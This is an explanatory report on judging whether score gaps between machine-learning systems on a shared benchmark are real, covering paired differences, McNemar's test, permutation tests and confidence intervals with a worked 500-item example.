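# Comparing two machine-learning systems on the same benchmark: when is a gap in scores real?

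## What is compared, and what could have come out differently

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score machine-learning systems. Developers cite the scores when they release a model, buyers use them to choose between products, and scientists use them to decide whether a new method works. The scores often differ by only a few percentage points. Two systems will almost never score exactly the same, even if neither is better, so anyone reading a ranking needs a way to tell a real difference from chance.

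Agents' Last Exam is a benchmark of long professional tasks, such as laying out a circuit board or turning a company's annual filing into structured financial data. In November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* had Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in first place, with 45.9% of the tasks fully completed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fully completed 43.4%. This version has 122 public tasks, so Gemini completed 56 and Claude 53, a gap of three tasks, or 2.5 percentage points.

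### Systems, items and gaps

Each question or task in a benchmark is an item, and whatever receives the score is a system. A system may be a bare model, but it is often a model together with its prompt, tools and settings. Gemini 4 Carbon and Opus 5.5 ran in different harnesses and at different effort settings. A harness is the software that gives a model its task, runs its tools and returns the results. Gemini ran in ALE-Claw at "high" effort, and Opus ran in Claude Code at "max".

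Such details can matter a great deal or hardly at all. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment by acting in it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in a harness that let it carry forward notes of its own choosing, and 99.9% in one that also preserved its reasoning state between requests. The effort setting differed too, so the harness may not account for the whole 37-point gap. On Agents' Last Exam, by contrast, MiniMax M3.1 Flash completed 29.5% of the tasks whether it ran in Codex or Claude Code.

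Sometimes it is unclear even which model is being tested. Some of Anthropic's protective policies pass a request to a weaker fallback model, and according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, professional testers using Claude Fable 5 could not readily tell which model was answering. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

The gap between two systems is the difference between their average scores on the same items. Published comparisons do not always use the same items for both systems. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points above Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam. OpenAI added that Fable's leaderboard results exclude nine tasks that used a fallback model. If Astra's average includes those nine tasks, some of the 5.5 points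 could come from a difference in difficulty between those tasks and the rest.

### A worked example with 500 items

This report applies every method to the same gap in scores, which comes from an invented data set. Systems A and B each answer the same 500 items once, and a grader marks each answer right or wrong.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **A right** | 320 | 30 | 350 |
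| **A wrong** | 45 | 105 | 150 |
| **Total** | 365 | 135 | 500 |

A gets 350 items right and scores 70.0%. B gets 365 right and scores 73.0%. The gap is 3 points, or 15 items.

The paired difference on an item is B's score minus A's. Here it is +1 on 45 items, −1 on 30 and 0 on the remaining 425. The average of all 500 paired differences is 15/500, which equals the gap in scores. Only the 75 discordant items, those that exactly one system gets right, contribute to the gap.

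The totals fix the difference between the two discordant counts at 15, but they don't determine the counts themselves. At one extreme, B gets right everything that A gets right and 15 items more, which makes 15 discordant items, all in B's favour. At the other extreme, A alone is right on 135 items and B alone on 150, so the systems disagree on 285 items. A leaderboard would show 70.0% and 73.0% in both cases. If knowing A's result on an item gave no clue to B's, one would expect about 204 discordant items. The example has far fewer because an item that is hard for one system tends to be hard for the other.

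The same arithmetic applies to Gemini 4 Carbon and Opus 5.5, which solved 56 and 53 of the 122 tasks. They could disagree on as few as 3 tasks or as many as 109. A reader who has only the two percentages cannot tell whether Gemini 4 Carbon solved every task that Opus 5.5 did plus 3 more, or whether the two systems solved entirely different tasks.

This is also why a comparison should keep the results item by item. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, sets out the reason with a simple model of the loss (the penalty for error) of system *i* on item *j*:

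loss(*i*, *j*) = μ + α(*i*) + β(*j*) + ε(*i*, *j*)

Here μ is the overall average, α(*i*) the effect of the system, β(*j*) the difficulty of the item and ε(*i*, *j*) whatever remains. Subtracting one system's loss from the other's on the same item cancels μ and β(*j*), leaving the difference between the systems plus the difference between the two remainders. Variation in difficulty, which may be the largest source of spread in either system's scores, no longer obscures the comparison. Williams points out that medical researchers seldom have this advantage, because they can usually give a patient only one of the two drugs under test. The cancellation is incomplete in practice because some items suit one system and not the other, and the model puts that effect in the remainder.

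### What could have varied

A gap in scores is real if it would survive had something incidental gone differently, so the answer depends on what one counts as incidental. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998), a study of how often common tests go wrong, names four sources of random variation: the test data, the training data, randomness inside the training procedure, and mislabelled test items. With language models, the sampling of answers is another source.

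**The items.** The 500 items are one selection from many possible ones, so two systems that would do equally well over all items of that kind can still score differently on these 500. Dietterich notes that this danger is greatest when the test set is small. About every six months, the maintainers of Agents' Last Exam release a new public subset, moving some private tasks into it and retiring old ones. The 122 tasks on which Gemini leads by three are therefore one of several selections the maintainers will have made.

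**Sampled answers.** The classifiers that Dietterich studied assign each input to one class, and they give the same answer if asked again. A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so it may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. With one attempt per item, an item that B solves 60% of the time enters the table only as right or wrong. Repeated attempts show this variation. On the coding benchmark described on Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, each model makes five attempts at each of 34 tasks. The headline score averages all the attempts, and the site also gives the best and worst of the five. Five attempts give a steadier estimate of how a model does on those 34 tasks, but they add no new tasks, so it helps to separate item noise (variation from the choice of items) from answer noise (variation from repeated attempts).

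**The training run.** Training a neural network starts from random initial weights and usually takes the training examples in a random order. A random seed, the number that fixes a program's sequence of random choices, determines both. With a different seed, the same procedure on the same data produces a different model with a somewhat different score, an effect called run variation. If B is a model from a single run, its 73.0% is one draw from the scores its training procedure could have produced, and the table of 500 items doesn't show how much those scores vary.

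**The training data.** A procedure may also do well on one training set and poorly on another of the same size and kind. Adding or deleting a few examples can change the result considerably. The statistician Leo Breiman called this instability and found it to be serious in decision trees, which are models that classify by a sequence of branching questions. For large language models, this variation mostly goes unmeasured, because nobody outside the developer can usually draw a second training set and the developer has little reason to pay for one.

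**The grader.** An answer key may contain mistakes. Dietterich observes that if a fixed fraction of the test items carry random wrong labels, no procedure can bring its error rate below that fraction. In the running example, a key with errors on 2% of the items would misjudge answers on 10 of them, which is enough to matter when the gap is 15. Agents' Last Exam uses deterministic graders that check work against a hidden reference, so the same output always gets the same mark. This removes the inconsistency that a human or language model might introduce, but a mistake in the reference would recur every time the item is graded.

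The scoring rule also affects the gap, although it is chosen rather than drawn at random. Snorkel AI lists a second figure for each system that gives partial credit for unfinished work. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 77.4% on that measure and Opus 5.5 scores 71.6%, so Gemini's lead grows from 2.5 points to 5.8. Kimi 3.1 Pro ties with Opus on completed tasks but leads it by 2.8 points on partial credit. Which rule is right depends on whether a half-finished task is worth anything to the person who wanted it done, and no statistical test can determine that.

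### A better score, a better model, a better training procedure

"B scored higher than A on these 500 items" describes a past result. The answers and their marks are enough to show that it is true, without any statistics.

"B is the better model" goes further, because it is about how the same two models, unchanged, would compare on items of the same kind that neither has seen.

"B's training procedure is better" goes further again, because it means that models trained with B's procedure would do better on average than models trained with A's. A training procedure consists of data, architecture, optimiser and settings, and it yields a different model each time it is run. Suppose ten runs of B's procedure would score anywhere from 69% to 75%, and ten runs of A's would cover the same range. The model that scored 73.0% might still be better than the one that scored 70.0%, and a company choosing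 between the two could reasonably take it. But a researcher who adopted B's procedure because of the same result would gain nothing.

Dietterich illustrates the difference with two products. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells trains one classifier and ships it in the machine, so it needs the best classifier. A company whose email program learns what each customer considers junk mail ships the learning procedure itself, which produces a new filter for each customer. The second company needs to know how the procedure performs over many training sets, and a single good filter is weak evidence of that.

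In experimental design, Williams distinguishes fixed factors, whose particular values interest the experimenter, from random factors, whose values come from a large set the experimenter wants to generalise over. In a comparison of two models, the models are fixed and the items are random. In a comparison of procedures, the procedures are fixed, and the training sets and seeds are random along with the items. Gemini 4 Carbon and Opus 5.5 are finished products, so run variation has little bearing on a customer's choice between them. Many research papers, however, propose a method and support it with the score of one trained model, which is direct evidence about the model but only indirect evidence about the method.

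### The statistical terms

The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is no real difference of the kind claimed. For a claim about two models, it may be that their average scores over all possible items are equal. For a claim about two training procedures, it may be that the models they produce would do equally well on average over many training runs.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming the null hypothesis is true. Researchers commonly call a gap "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05, a threshold set by convention.

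A false positive, or Type I error, is finding a difference where none exists. A false negative, or Type II error, is failing to find a difference that exists. Power is the probability that a test detects a real gap of a stated size, so a test with 80% power for a 3-point gap misses such a gap one time in five.

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimated average or gap. If the 500 items are a random draw from a large supply, the standard error of A's 70.0% is about 2 points. The gap has its own standard error, which depends on the discordant items.

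A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. The 95% interval for A's score is about 66% to 74%.

A p-value is calculated on the assumption that there is no difference, so it cannot also be the probability of that assumption. A p-value of 0.04 therefore does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 4% chance of being true, or that the difference has a 96% chance of being real. Williams reproduces the American Statistical Association's warning against these common misreadings. Suppose a laboratory tries 100 changes to a model, of which 10 really help, and uses a test with a 5% false-positive rate and 50% power. On average, it will find 5 of the useful changes and also pass 4.5 of the 90 useless ones, so nearly half of its significant results will be false even though all of them have p-values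 below 0.05.

With enough items, a test will detect a difference of a tenth of a point, so a small p-value does not mean that the gap is large or that it matters.

### Four positions

Researchers disagree about which of these variations a comparison has to allow for and how to express the result. Some take a randomisation approach, holding the items fixed and calculating how often swapping the two systems' labels at random, item by item, would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Others take a sampling approach, treating the items as a sample from a larger supply and calculating a standard error and a confidence interval for the gap. Supporters of repeated runs argue that a claim about a training procedure needs several models trained by each procedure, because a single pair of models can't show how much results vary between runs. Williams and others who take a Bayesian approach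 estimate how probable gaps of different sizes are given the data, including gaps too small to matter.

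## Judging the gap on these items alone: swapping the labels

Suppose the 500 items are the whole job: a museum has 500 photographs to caption, both systems have captioned all of them, and a curator has marked each caption right or wrong. B has 15 more right captions than A, so the museum should use B's. A p-value couldn't change that advice, because nothing about the job is still uncertain. Kotawala (2026) points out in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* that the gap is a fixed quantity and needs no test unless the items stand in for a larger supply of possible items.

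Most readers of a leaderboard, unlike the museum, have no use for the 500 answers themselves. They care about B's lead only as a sign that B is better. Yet two equally good systems might well split 75 disagreements 45 to 30, much as a fair coin might land heads 45 times in 75. The randomisation test measures how unusual such a split would be if the names "A" and "B" had nothing to do with the marks. As Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell (2022) explain in *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics*, if a system's name carries no information about its results, nobody has grounds for preferring one system to the other.

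### The procedure

The test needs only the two columns of marks and a source of random numbers.

1. Compute the gap. In the example it is 15 items, or 3 points.
2. Toss a coin for each item. On heads, swap the two systems' scores on that item. On tails, leave them alone.
3. Recompute the gap from the shuffled scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and count the shuffles whose gap is at least as large as the original. In a two-sided test the direction doesn't matter, so a shuffle that puts A ahead by 15 also counts.
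5. Add one to the count, add one to the number of shuffles, and divide. The result is the p-value.

If 1,052 of 9,999 shuffles gave a gap of 15 items or more in either direction, the p-value would be 1,053/10,000, or about 0.105. Swapping the labels within each item preserves its difficulty, because an item that both systems got wrong is still wrong for both after the swap.

The extra one in step 5 counts the original arrangement, which the coins could also have produced. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2016) found that many software packages leave it out, which typically understates the p-value by about one divided by the number of shuffles. Those packages can even return a p-value of exactly zero, which a complete list of arrangements could never give, because the original always matches itself. The error does most harm when a researcher corrects for many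 comparisons, since zero multiplied by any correction factor is still zero. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (Ramdas, Barber and colleagues, 2022) shows that with the extra one, the false-positive rate never exceeds the chosen threshold, however few shuffles the researcher draws. The number of shuffles does limit how small the p-value can get, and with 99 shuffles it cannot be less than 0.01.

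### Right or wrong marks: McNemar's test

On 425 of the 500 items the two systems have the same mark, so a swap changes nothing. The shuffled gap depends only on the coins for the 75 discordant items, and the random shuffling becomes unnecessary. The p-value is the probability that 75 tosses of a fair coin give at least 45 heads or at most 30:

p = 2 × [C(75,45) + C(75,46) + … + C(75,75)] / 2⁷⁵ ≈ 0.105

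Here C(75,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items out of 75. This calculation is the exact version of McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Before computers, researchers relied on an approximation that needs only the two discordant counts, *b* and *c*:

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

The result was compared with a table of the chi-square distribution. A continuity correction subtracts 1 from the difference between *b* and *c* before squaring, to allow for counts being whole numbers. The mid-p version of the exact test counts only half the probability of the observed split.

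| Version, for 45 against 30 | Statistic | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exact | – | 0.105 |
| Mid-p | – | 0.085 |
| Chi-square | 3.00 | 0.083 |
| Chi-square with continuity correction | 2.61 | 0.106 |

None of the four p-values is below 0.05. B would have needed to win 47 of the 75 discordant items for an exact p-value under 0.05, which would have made the gap 3.8 points.

The same 3-point gap can produce very different p-values. The exact p-value would be 0.00006 with 15 discordant items, all in B's favour, but about 0.41 with 285 discordant items split 150 to 135. Published percentages alone can still sometimes rule out a significant result. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Claude Opus 5.5 by three tasks. The p-value would be lowest if the two disagreed on only those three tasks, and even then the two-sided value would be 0.25, the chance that three tosses of a fair coin all land the same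 way.

The choice of version rarely matters, but it can when the p-value is close to the threshold. Kotawala compares two open-weight models, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, on the 10,042 items of HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, and finds a gap of 0.46 points. The chi-square version gives p = 0.049 and the exact version gives 0.054, so whether the gap is significant at the 5% level depends on the version used. In simulations with 500 items, Kotawala found that all the versions had false-positive rates within about a percentage point of 5%. When the sample size was chosen to give 80% power, the chi-square and mid-p versions had a median power of 79%, against 76% for the exact and continuity-corrected versions. The exact test is conservative because its p-value can take only certain values, and the largest one below 0.05 may be well below it.

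A common rule is to use the exact test for fewer than 25 discordant items and the continuity-corrected approximation for more. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) follows this rule. Computers now do the exact calculation instantly at either size, so there is little reason to switch to the approximation. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses the exact test throughout to compare a Yiddish language model with a Llama model at reducing words to their dictionary forms.

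### Scores that are not simple averages

McNemar's test works for accuracy because accuracy is an average of marks on single items. Many language tasks use scores of another kind. A program that searches text for grammatical relations, such as which noun is the subject of which verb, can miss real relations and can also report false ones. Recall is the share of real relations that it finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. The F-score combines them:

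F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F-score is computed from all the items together, so the usual formulas for a paired comparison, which average per-item scores, don't apply. Shuffling still works because it needs no formula for the chance error. A researcher swaps the outputs, recomputes the F-score, and sees how much it changes.

*More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences* (Yeh, 2000) introduced many language researchers to this approach. Yeh took it from Eric Noreen's 1989 book on computer-intensive tests, and credited the Message Understanding Conferences, a series of contests for programs that extract information from text, with using it earlier. In one example, Yeh compared two methods for finding a kind of relation that occurred 103 times in the text. Both methods found 19 of these relations, method I alone found 28, and method II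 alone found 6. Both also reported 5 false relations, method I reported 43 more, and method II reported 9 more.

Yeh left the reports that both methods had made unchanged and randomly assigned each of the remaining 86 to one method or the other. When there were 20 or fewer reports to assign, Yeh tried every possible assignment. There are far too many ways to assign 86 reports, so Yeh drew 1,048,576 random assignments, then repeated the procedure to check that the answer was stable.

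| Measure | Method I | Method II | Shuffles with at least as large a difference | One-sided p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Recall | 45.6% | 24.3% | 96 | 0.00009 |
| Precision | 49.5% | 64.1% | 25,770 | 0.025 |
| F-score | 47.5% | 35.2% | 14,794 | 0.014 |

The coin-flip calculation applies to recall, because recall is an average over the 103 real relations, and so provides a further check. The 28 to 6 split gives a probability of about 0.0001, in line with the shuffles.

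On precision, the older chi-square test, which treats the two methods' results as independent, gave a p-value between 0.10 and 0.20, while the two-sided randomisation test gave one below 0.04. Yeh traced such disagreements to the assumption of independence. Two programs tested on the same text tend to find the same easy relations, and in 40 comparisons between variants of one program, the correlation between their results was always positive and usually above 0.5. Assuming independence overstates the standard error of the gap by 41% at a correlation of 0.5 and by 124% at 0.8, so real improvements can look like chance.

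Yeh's shuffles treat the 86 reports as independent, but reports from the same passage may not be. Yeh acknowledged this and left it for later work.

### An exact answer without random shuffles

Random shuffling gives slightly different p-values on each run. Going through every arrangement would give an exact p-value, but 500 items have 2⁵⁰⁰ arrangements. Zmigrod and colleagues found a way to compute the exact p-value without going through them all. It works for any score that adds up whole numbers over items, such as the number of words a program labels correctly in each sentence.

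Their algorithm tracks the possible totals instead of the arrangements. Suppose B labels two more words correctly than A in the first sentence, one more in the second and one fewer in the third, for a total lead of 2. After the first coin, B's lead is +2 or −2, each with probability 1/2. After the second, it is +3, +1, −1 or −3, each with probability 1/4. After the third, it is +4, +2, 0, −2 or −4, with probabilities 1/8, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. The eight arrangements give only five totals because some arrangements have the same total. A lead of at least 2 in either direction has probability 3/4, which is the two-sided p-value.

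Each new item doubles the number of arrangements but widens the range of possible totals by only a fixed amount. If *N* is the number of items and *G* is the largest possible difference on one of them, adding items one at a time takes a number of steps proportional to *GN*². The paper's faster method splits the items into halves, works out the totals for each half and merges them with the fast Fourier transform, which combines long lists of numbers quickly. The time then grows as *GN* × log(*GN*) × log *N*. In a test on simulated results for 10,000 sentences, the exact calculation took about a tenth of a second, ten times faster than 20,000 random shuffles.

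The algorithm also handles F-scores, but it must then track the number of right and wrong outputs from each system, four totals at once. The computation grows with roughly the fourth power of the number of items, so random shuffling is still the practical method for F-scores on a large benchmark.

### Who tossed the coins?

The randomisation test comes from experiments in which somebody actually tossed coins or did the equivalent. In *The Design of Experiments* (1935), the statistician Ronald Fisher described a colleague who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2025) recounts that Fisher would prepare four cups each way and present all eight in random order. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight cups had the milk first. Because the order is random, if she cannot taste the difference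 she has a 1 in 70 chance of sorting the cups perfectly, however she guesses.

The same reasoning applies to pairs of plots in a field. A coin toss decides which plot in each pair gets the fertiliser, so if the fertiliser does nothing, reversing any toss would not have changed any yield. Swapping the labels in the analysis then gives the results that other tosses would have produced. Fisher considered "the physical act of randomisation" necessary for any valid test of significance.

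The coin flips in step 2 happen only in the analyst's computer. Nobody randomly assigned the benchmark answers to systems A and B, and no coin flip could have made A's answer come from B. Statisticians noticed long ago that people were using the same calculation outside randomised experiments. According to Hemerik (2023), in *On the term "randomization test"*, Egon Pearson used that phrase in 1937 for tests on data from randomised experiments, and "permutation test" appeared in the early 1950s, when George Box and a co-author wanted a name that didn't suggest such experiments. Usage has been inconsistent ever since. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, attribute much of the confusion to teaching, because the two tests are identical in the simplest textbook example. Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea and differences between permutation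 tests and randomization tests*, would keep "randomization test" for cases in which someone has randomised a treatment. By that standard, the test on the 500 items is a permutation test, although language researchers have used both names for it.

The difference matters because a permutation test needs another justification for swapping labels by coin flip. That justification is exchangeability, which means that under the null hypothesis "A right, B wrong" is exactly as likely on an item as "A wrong, B right". Either of two sources of chance can provide it. If the systems sample their answers, the two marks on an item are exchangeable when both systems have the same probability of getting it right. If the items are random draws from a larger supply, the marks are exchangeable when items that only A can solve are as common in the supply as items that only B can solve.

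The museum has neither source of chance, because the photographs and the captions are both fixed. It could still compute p = 0.105, but this would only describe how lopsided the 75 disagreements are. The argument for not using a test is therefore correct under its own assumptions. People who apply the test to a leaderboard are relying on some randomness in the answers or the items, whether or not they say so.

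Actual random assignment also lets a researcher assume less. A permutation test on a benchmark usually requires the items to be independent. Hemerik points out that a randomised experiment on one school class gives a valid result for that class even if the pupils influence each other, because only the assignment is random.

### Sharp and weak null hypotheses

Fisher's null hypothesis is that the treatment has no effect on anyone or anything in the experiment. Let *Y*ᵢ(1) be the outcome for unit *i* with the treatment and *Y*ᵢ(0) its outcome without. The sharp null is

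*Y*ᵢ(1) = *Y*ᵢ(0) for every *i*

The weak null, associated with the statistician Jerzy Neyman, is that the effects average out to zero:

average of [*Y*ᵢ(1) − *Y*ᵢ(0)] = 0

The weak null allows the fertiliser to help some plots and harm others. It is usually closer to what people want to know, but it is harder to test. Each plot either gets fertiliser or doesn't, so half of the outcomes are always missing, and the weak null doesn't determine them. Under the sharp null, each plot's missing outcome equals its observed one, so an analyst can work out what any other assignment would have produced.

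Both systems answer every benchmark item, so no outcomes are missing and anyone can check whether their marks are identical. One discordant item is enough to refute the sharp null, and the example has 75. The weak null, that the average difference is zero, is also false for these marks, because the difference is 3 points. The p-value of 0.105 must therefore be about the probabilities behind the marks rather than the marks themselves. The hypothesis is either that the systems are equally likely to succeed on each item (a sharp null) or that they are equally likely to succeed on average (a weak one).

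The distinction makes no practical difference when items are marked right or wrong and drawn independently from a larger supply. The paired difference can only be +1, 0 or −1. If it averages zero over the whole supply, +1 and −1 must be equally common, as the coin-flip calculation assumes. The exact McNemar test is therefore valid for the weak null here, even if B is much better at algebra and much worse at geometry.

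Partial credit is more troublesome because differences can average zero without being symmetric. Suppose B scores 10 points higher than A on 90% of all items of some kind and 90 points lower on the other 10%, so the two systems are equal on average. A benchmark of ten such items has a 35% chance of including none on which B scores lower. B then wins all ten items by 10 points each, and the test gives a p-value of 2/1,024, or 0.002. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that this problem fades as the number of items grows. If the true average difference is zero, swapping gives the right false-positive rate in large samples even when the differences aren't symmetric. With 500 items like these, the rate would be close to 5%.

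Dividing the gap by its standard error, both in the original data and in every shuffle, is a well-known remedy for failures under the weak null. *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* (Wu and Ding, 2018) shows that such a test is exact under the sharp null and, in large samples, doesn't exceed its stated false-positive rate under the weak null. The remedy helps when the two systems answer different items. Suppose A answers 100 items and B answers 400 others, and both would average 60% in the long run, but A's partial-credit scores have a standard deviation of 40 points and B's only 10. The gap has a standard error of about 4.0 points. Shuffling all 500 scores between the systems mixes the two spreads and gives a standard error of only about 2.2 points, so a test with a nominal 5% false-positive rate would find a difference about 28% of the time. Dividing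 by a standard error calculated from each system's own spread corrects this.

When both systems answer the same items, dividing the gap by its standard error doesn't change the p-value. Swapping the marks on an item reverses the sign of its paired difference but leaves the square unchanged, and the usual standard error depends only on the squares and the gap itself. A shuffle with a larger gap therefore always has a larger ratio. For the ten-item benchmark above, only adding items would help.

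### Randomising the evaluation itself

An evaluator can randomise many of the test conditions, though not which system wrote an answer. The evaluator can flip a coin to decide which system attempts an item first, which of two machines each system runs on, which of two graders marks each answer, or which answer a judge sees first.

Suppose an evaluator has two machines, and one is so slow that programs sometimes run out of time. For each item, the evaluator tosses a coin to decide which machine runs system A, and the other machine runs B. The experimental unit is a slot, such as "item 17 on the slow machine". Only one system runs in each slot, so the other system's outcome there is missing, as it is for a plot of land. A discordant item no longer refutes the sharp null, because the slow machine might have caused the failure. The evaluator again uses the exact McNemar test, but each swap now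 corresponds to an actual coin toss.

*On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null* (Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) proves that the exact McNemar test is valid for the weak null in this design, at any sample size. The evaluator may conclude that B does better than A on average over these slots, without assuming that the items are a random sample or independent. The proof covers only right or wrong outcomes. For graded scores, the paper gives an example in which the test produces too many false positives.

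Their results also cover a judge, human or machine, who sees two answers side by side and picks the better one. Judges may favour whichever answer comes first. Suppose that, on 200 items, a judge prefers B's answer regardless of order on 40, A's regardless of order on 40, and whichever comes first on the other 120. The judge has no overall preference between the systems, but B would win 160 of the 200 comparisons if the evaluator always showed its answer first. If a coin toss decides the order for each item, B can expect to win 100.

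This example also shows why the weak null causes no trouble here. The coin-flip test treats all 200 verdicts as tosses of a fair coin, which would give B's total a standard deviation of 7.1. But only the 120 verdicts that depend on the order can vary, so the true standard deviation is 5.5. Because the total varies less than the test assumes, the evaluator would find a false difference less than 1% of the time at the 5% threshold. Sudijono and colleagues prove that the error is always in this safe direction for right or wrong outcomes with fair coins. Overestimating the variation does reduce the test's power somewhat.

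The analyst has to swap labels by the same procedure the evaluator used to assign the runs. If the evaluator flipped a coin for each batch of 50 items to assign the machines, the analyst must swap whole batches. Ten batches allow 1,024 arrangements, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is about 0.002. If the evaluator ran all of A's items on Monday and all of B's on Tuesday, there are only two arrangements. They give gaps of the same size in opposite directions, so the two-sided p-value is 1 whatever the scores. This design can't distinguish a difference between the systems from a difference between the days.

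### What is swapped decides what the conclusion covers

Some comparisons offer a choice of what to swap. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, compared automatic metrics, which are programs that score the quality of a summary. A good metric agrees with human judges, so they measured how closely each metric's scores correlated with human ones. Each metric's scores form a table with a row for each summarisation system and a column for each document. One of their data sets has 16 systems and 100 documents.

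To compare two metrics, a researcher can swap their scores in three ways:

- **By row.** One coin per summarisation system swaps the two metrics' scores on all of that system's summaries. The conclusion extends to similar systems, but only on these documents.
- **By column.** One coin per document swaps the scores of all the systems on it. The conclusion extends to similar documents, but only for these systems.
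- **By cell.** One coin per summary swaps its two scores. Deutsch and his co-authors expect the conclusion to extend to both new systems and new documents.

They recommend swapping by cell, since metrics usually have to score new systems on new documents. To measure how often this test detects a real difference, they made a worse version of ROUGE, a metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. The worse version used only a random share of each summary's words. Over 1,000 trials at each share size, swapping by cell identified the better metric more often than the two alternatives they tried, a test based on resampling the table and an older test that assumes normally distributed scores.

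The simulation measured how often the tests found a real difference, but not how often swapping by cell would find a false one between two equally good metrics. False differences are a concern because tossing a separate coin for every cell treats the 1,600 summaries as unrelated, although all 100 summaries from one system may share the same faults. A metric that happens to suit two or three of the 16 systems could then appear better in general.

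With two finished models and 500 items, a researcher can only swap the pair of marks on each item. A researcher who has trained several models with each procedure can also swap whole runs. Either way, the conclusion extends beyond the data only if the items or runs resemble the ones the researcher wants to generalise to. For the items, that depends on how someone chose them, which the coin tosses can't change.

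## Treating the items as a sample of possible items

A firm that tests two systems on 500 past customer questions wants to know which will do better on next month's questions. People who take the sampling approach therefore treat the gap on the 500 questions as an estimate of the true gap, which nobody can observe directly. *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval* (Bestgen, 2022) defines the true gap as the difference that would appear if both systems ran on all the data they could process.

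Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that a benchmark's questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population". A system's average score over that population is the skill the benchmark is meant to measure, and its score on the benchmark is that average plus a random error. Under this assumption, textbook formulas give the size of the error.

### The standard error of the gap

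Let *A* and *B* be the two systems' marks on an item, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and let *D* = *B* − *A* be the paired difference. The gap is the average of *D* over *n* items. If the items are independent draws, the variance of an average is the variance of one draw divided by *n*, so

SE(gap) = √(Var(*D*) / *n*)

Var(*D*) is the average squared distance of *B* − *A* from its mean. Expanding the square gives the variance of each system's marks and a cross term:

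Var(*D*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

The covariance, Cov(*A*, *B*), is positive when the systems tend to succeed on the same items. For right or wrong marks, each variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the system's accuracy, and the covariance is the share of items that both get right minus the product of the two accuracies. In the example:

- Var(*A*) = 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.2100
- Var(*B*) = 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.1971
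- Cov(*A*, *B*) = 0.64 − 0.70 × 0.73 = 0.1290
- Var(*D*) = 0.2100 + 0.1971 − 0.2580 = 0.1491

The standard error of the gap is √(0.1491/500), or 1.73 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, from about −0.4 to 6.4 points. The gap is 1.74 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.08, the same as the p-value from the chi-square version of McNemar's test. With one answer per item, this standard error includes answer noise as well as item noise.

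Someone who has only the two percentages can't calculate the covariance and has to leave it out. The standard error is then √(0.4071/500), or 2.85 points, so the interval runs from −2.6 to 8.6 and the gap is 1.05 standard errors from zero. This calculation would be right if A and B had answered two separate samples of 500 items.

Pairing costs nothing when both systems have already answered the same items, and Miller calls the improvement "free". Miller also asks developers to publish the correlation between the two systems' item scores, since a reader can combine it with the two separate standard errors:

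SE(gap)² = SE(*A*)² + SE(*B*)² − 2 × correlation × SE(*A*) × SE(*B*)

The correlation in the example is 0.63, and the formula again gives 1.73 points.

### Overlapping error bars

Checking whether two systems' 95% error bars overlap does not show whether the gap between their scores is real, as Arawjo (2026) notes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. The paper lists this check among the common ways of choosing a winner. Many charts show each system's score with its own error bar, and readers often take overlapping bars to mean that there is no real difference.

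In the example, A's bar runs from 66.0% to 74.0% and B's from 69.1% to 76.9%. The two bars depend only on the two accuracies and the number of items, so they would look the same however often the systems disagreed. The interval for the gap would not:

| Discordant items | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | 0.76 points | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| 75 | 1.73 points | −0.4 to 6.4 |
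| 285 | 3.37 points | −3.6 to 9.6 |

With 15 discordant items the evidence for B is strong, although the bars overlap by almost 5 points.

Requiring that the error bars not overlap is too strict, even for separate samples. Near these accuracies, the bars stop overlapping only when the gap reaches about 7.9 points, but a gap of 5.6 points is significant in an unpaired test, and about 3.4 points is enough in a paired test with 75 discordant items. If the bars don't overlap, the paired difference is significant too, because the standard error of a gap can never exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors.

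In Miller's invented example, two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, score 65.5% and 63.0% on 5,000 mathematics problems. Their error bars overlap slightly, but the paired interval for Galleon's lead is 1.2 to 3.8 points. Dreadnought has a larger lead, 3.1 points, on 164 coding problems, but the interval for that lead includes zero.

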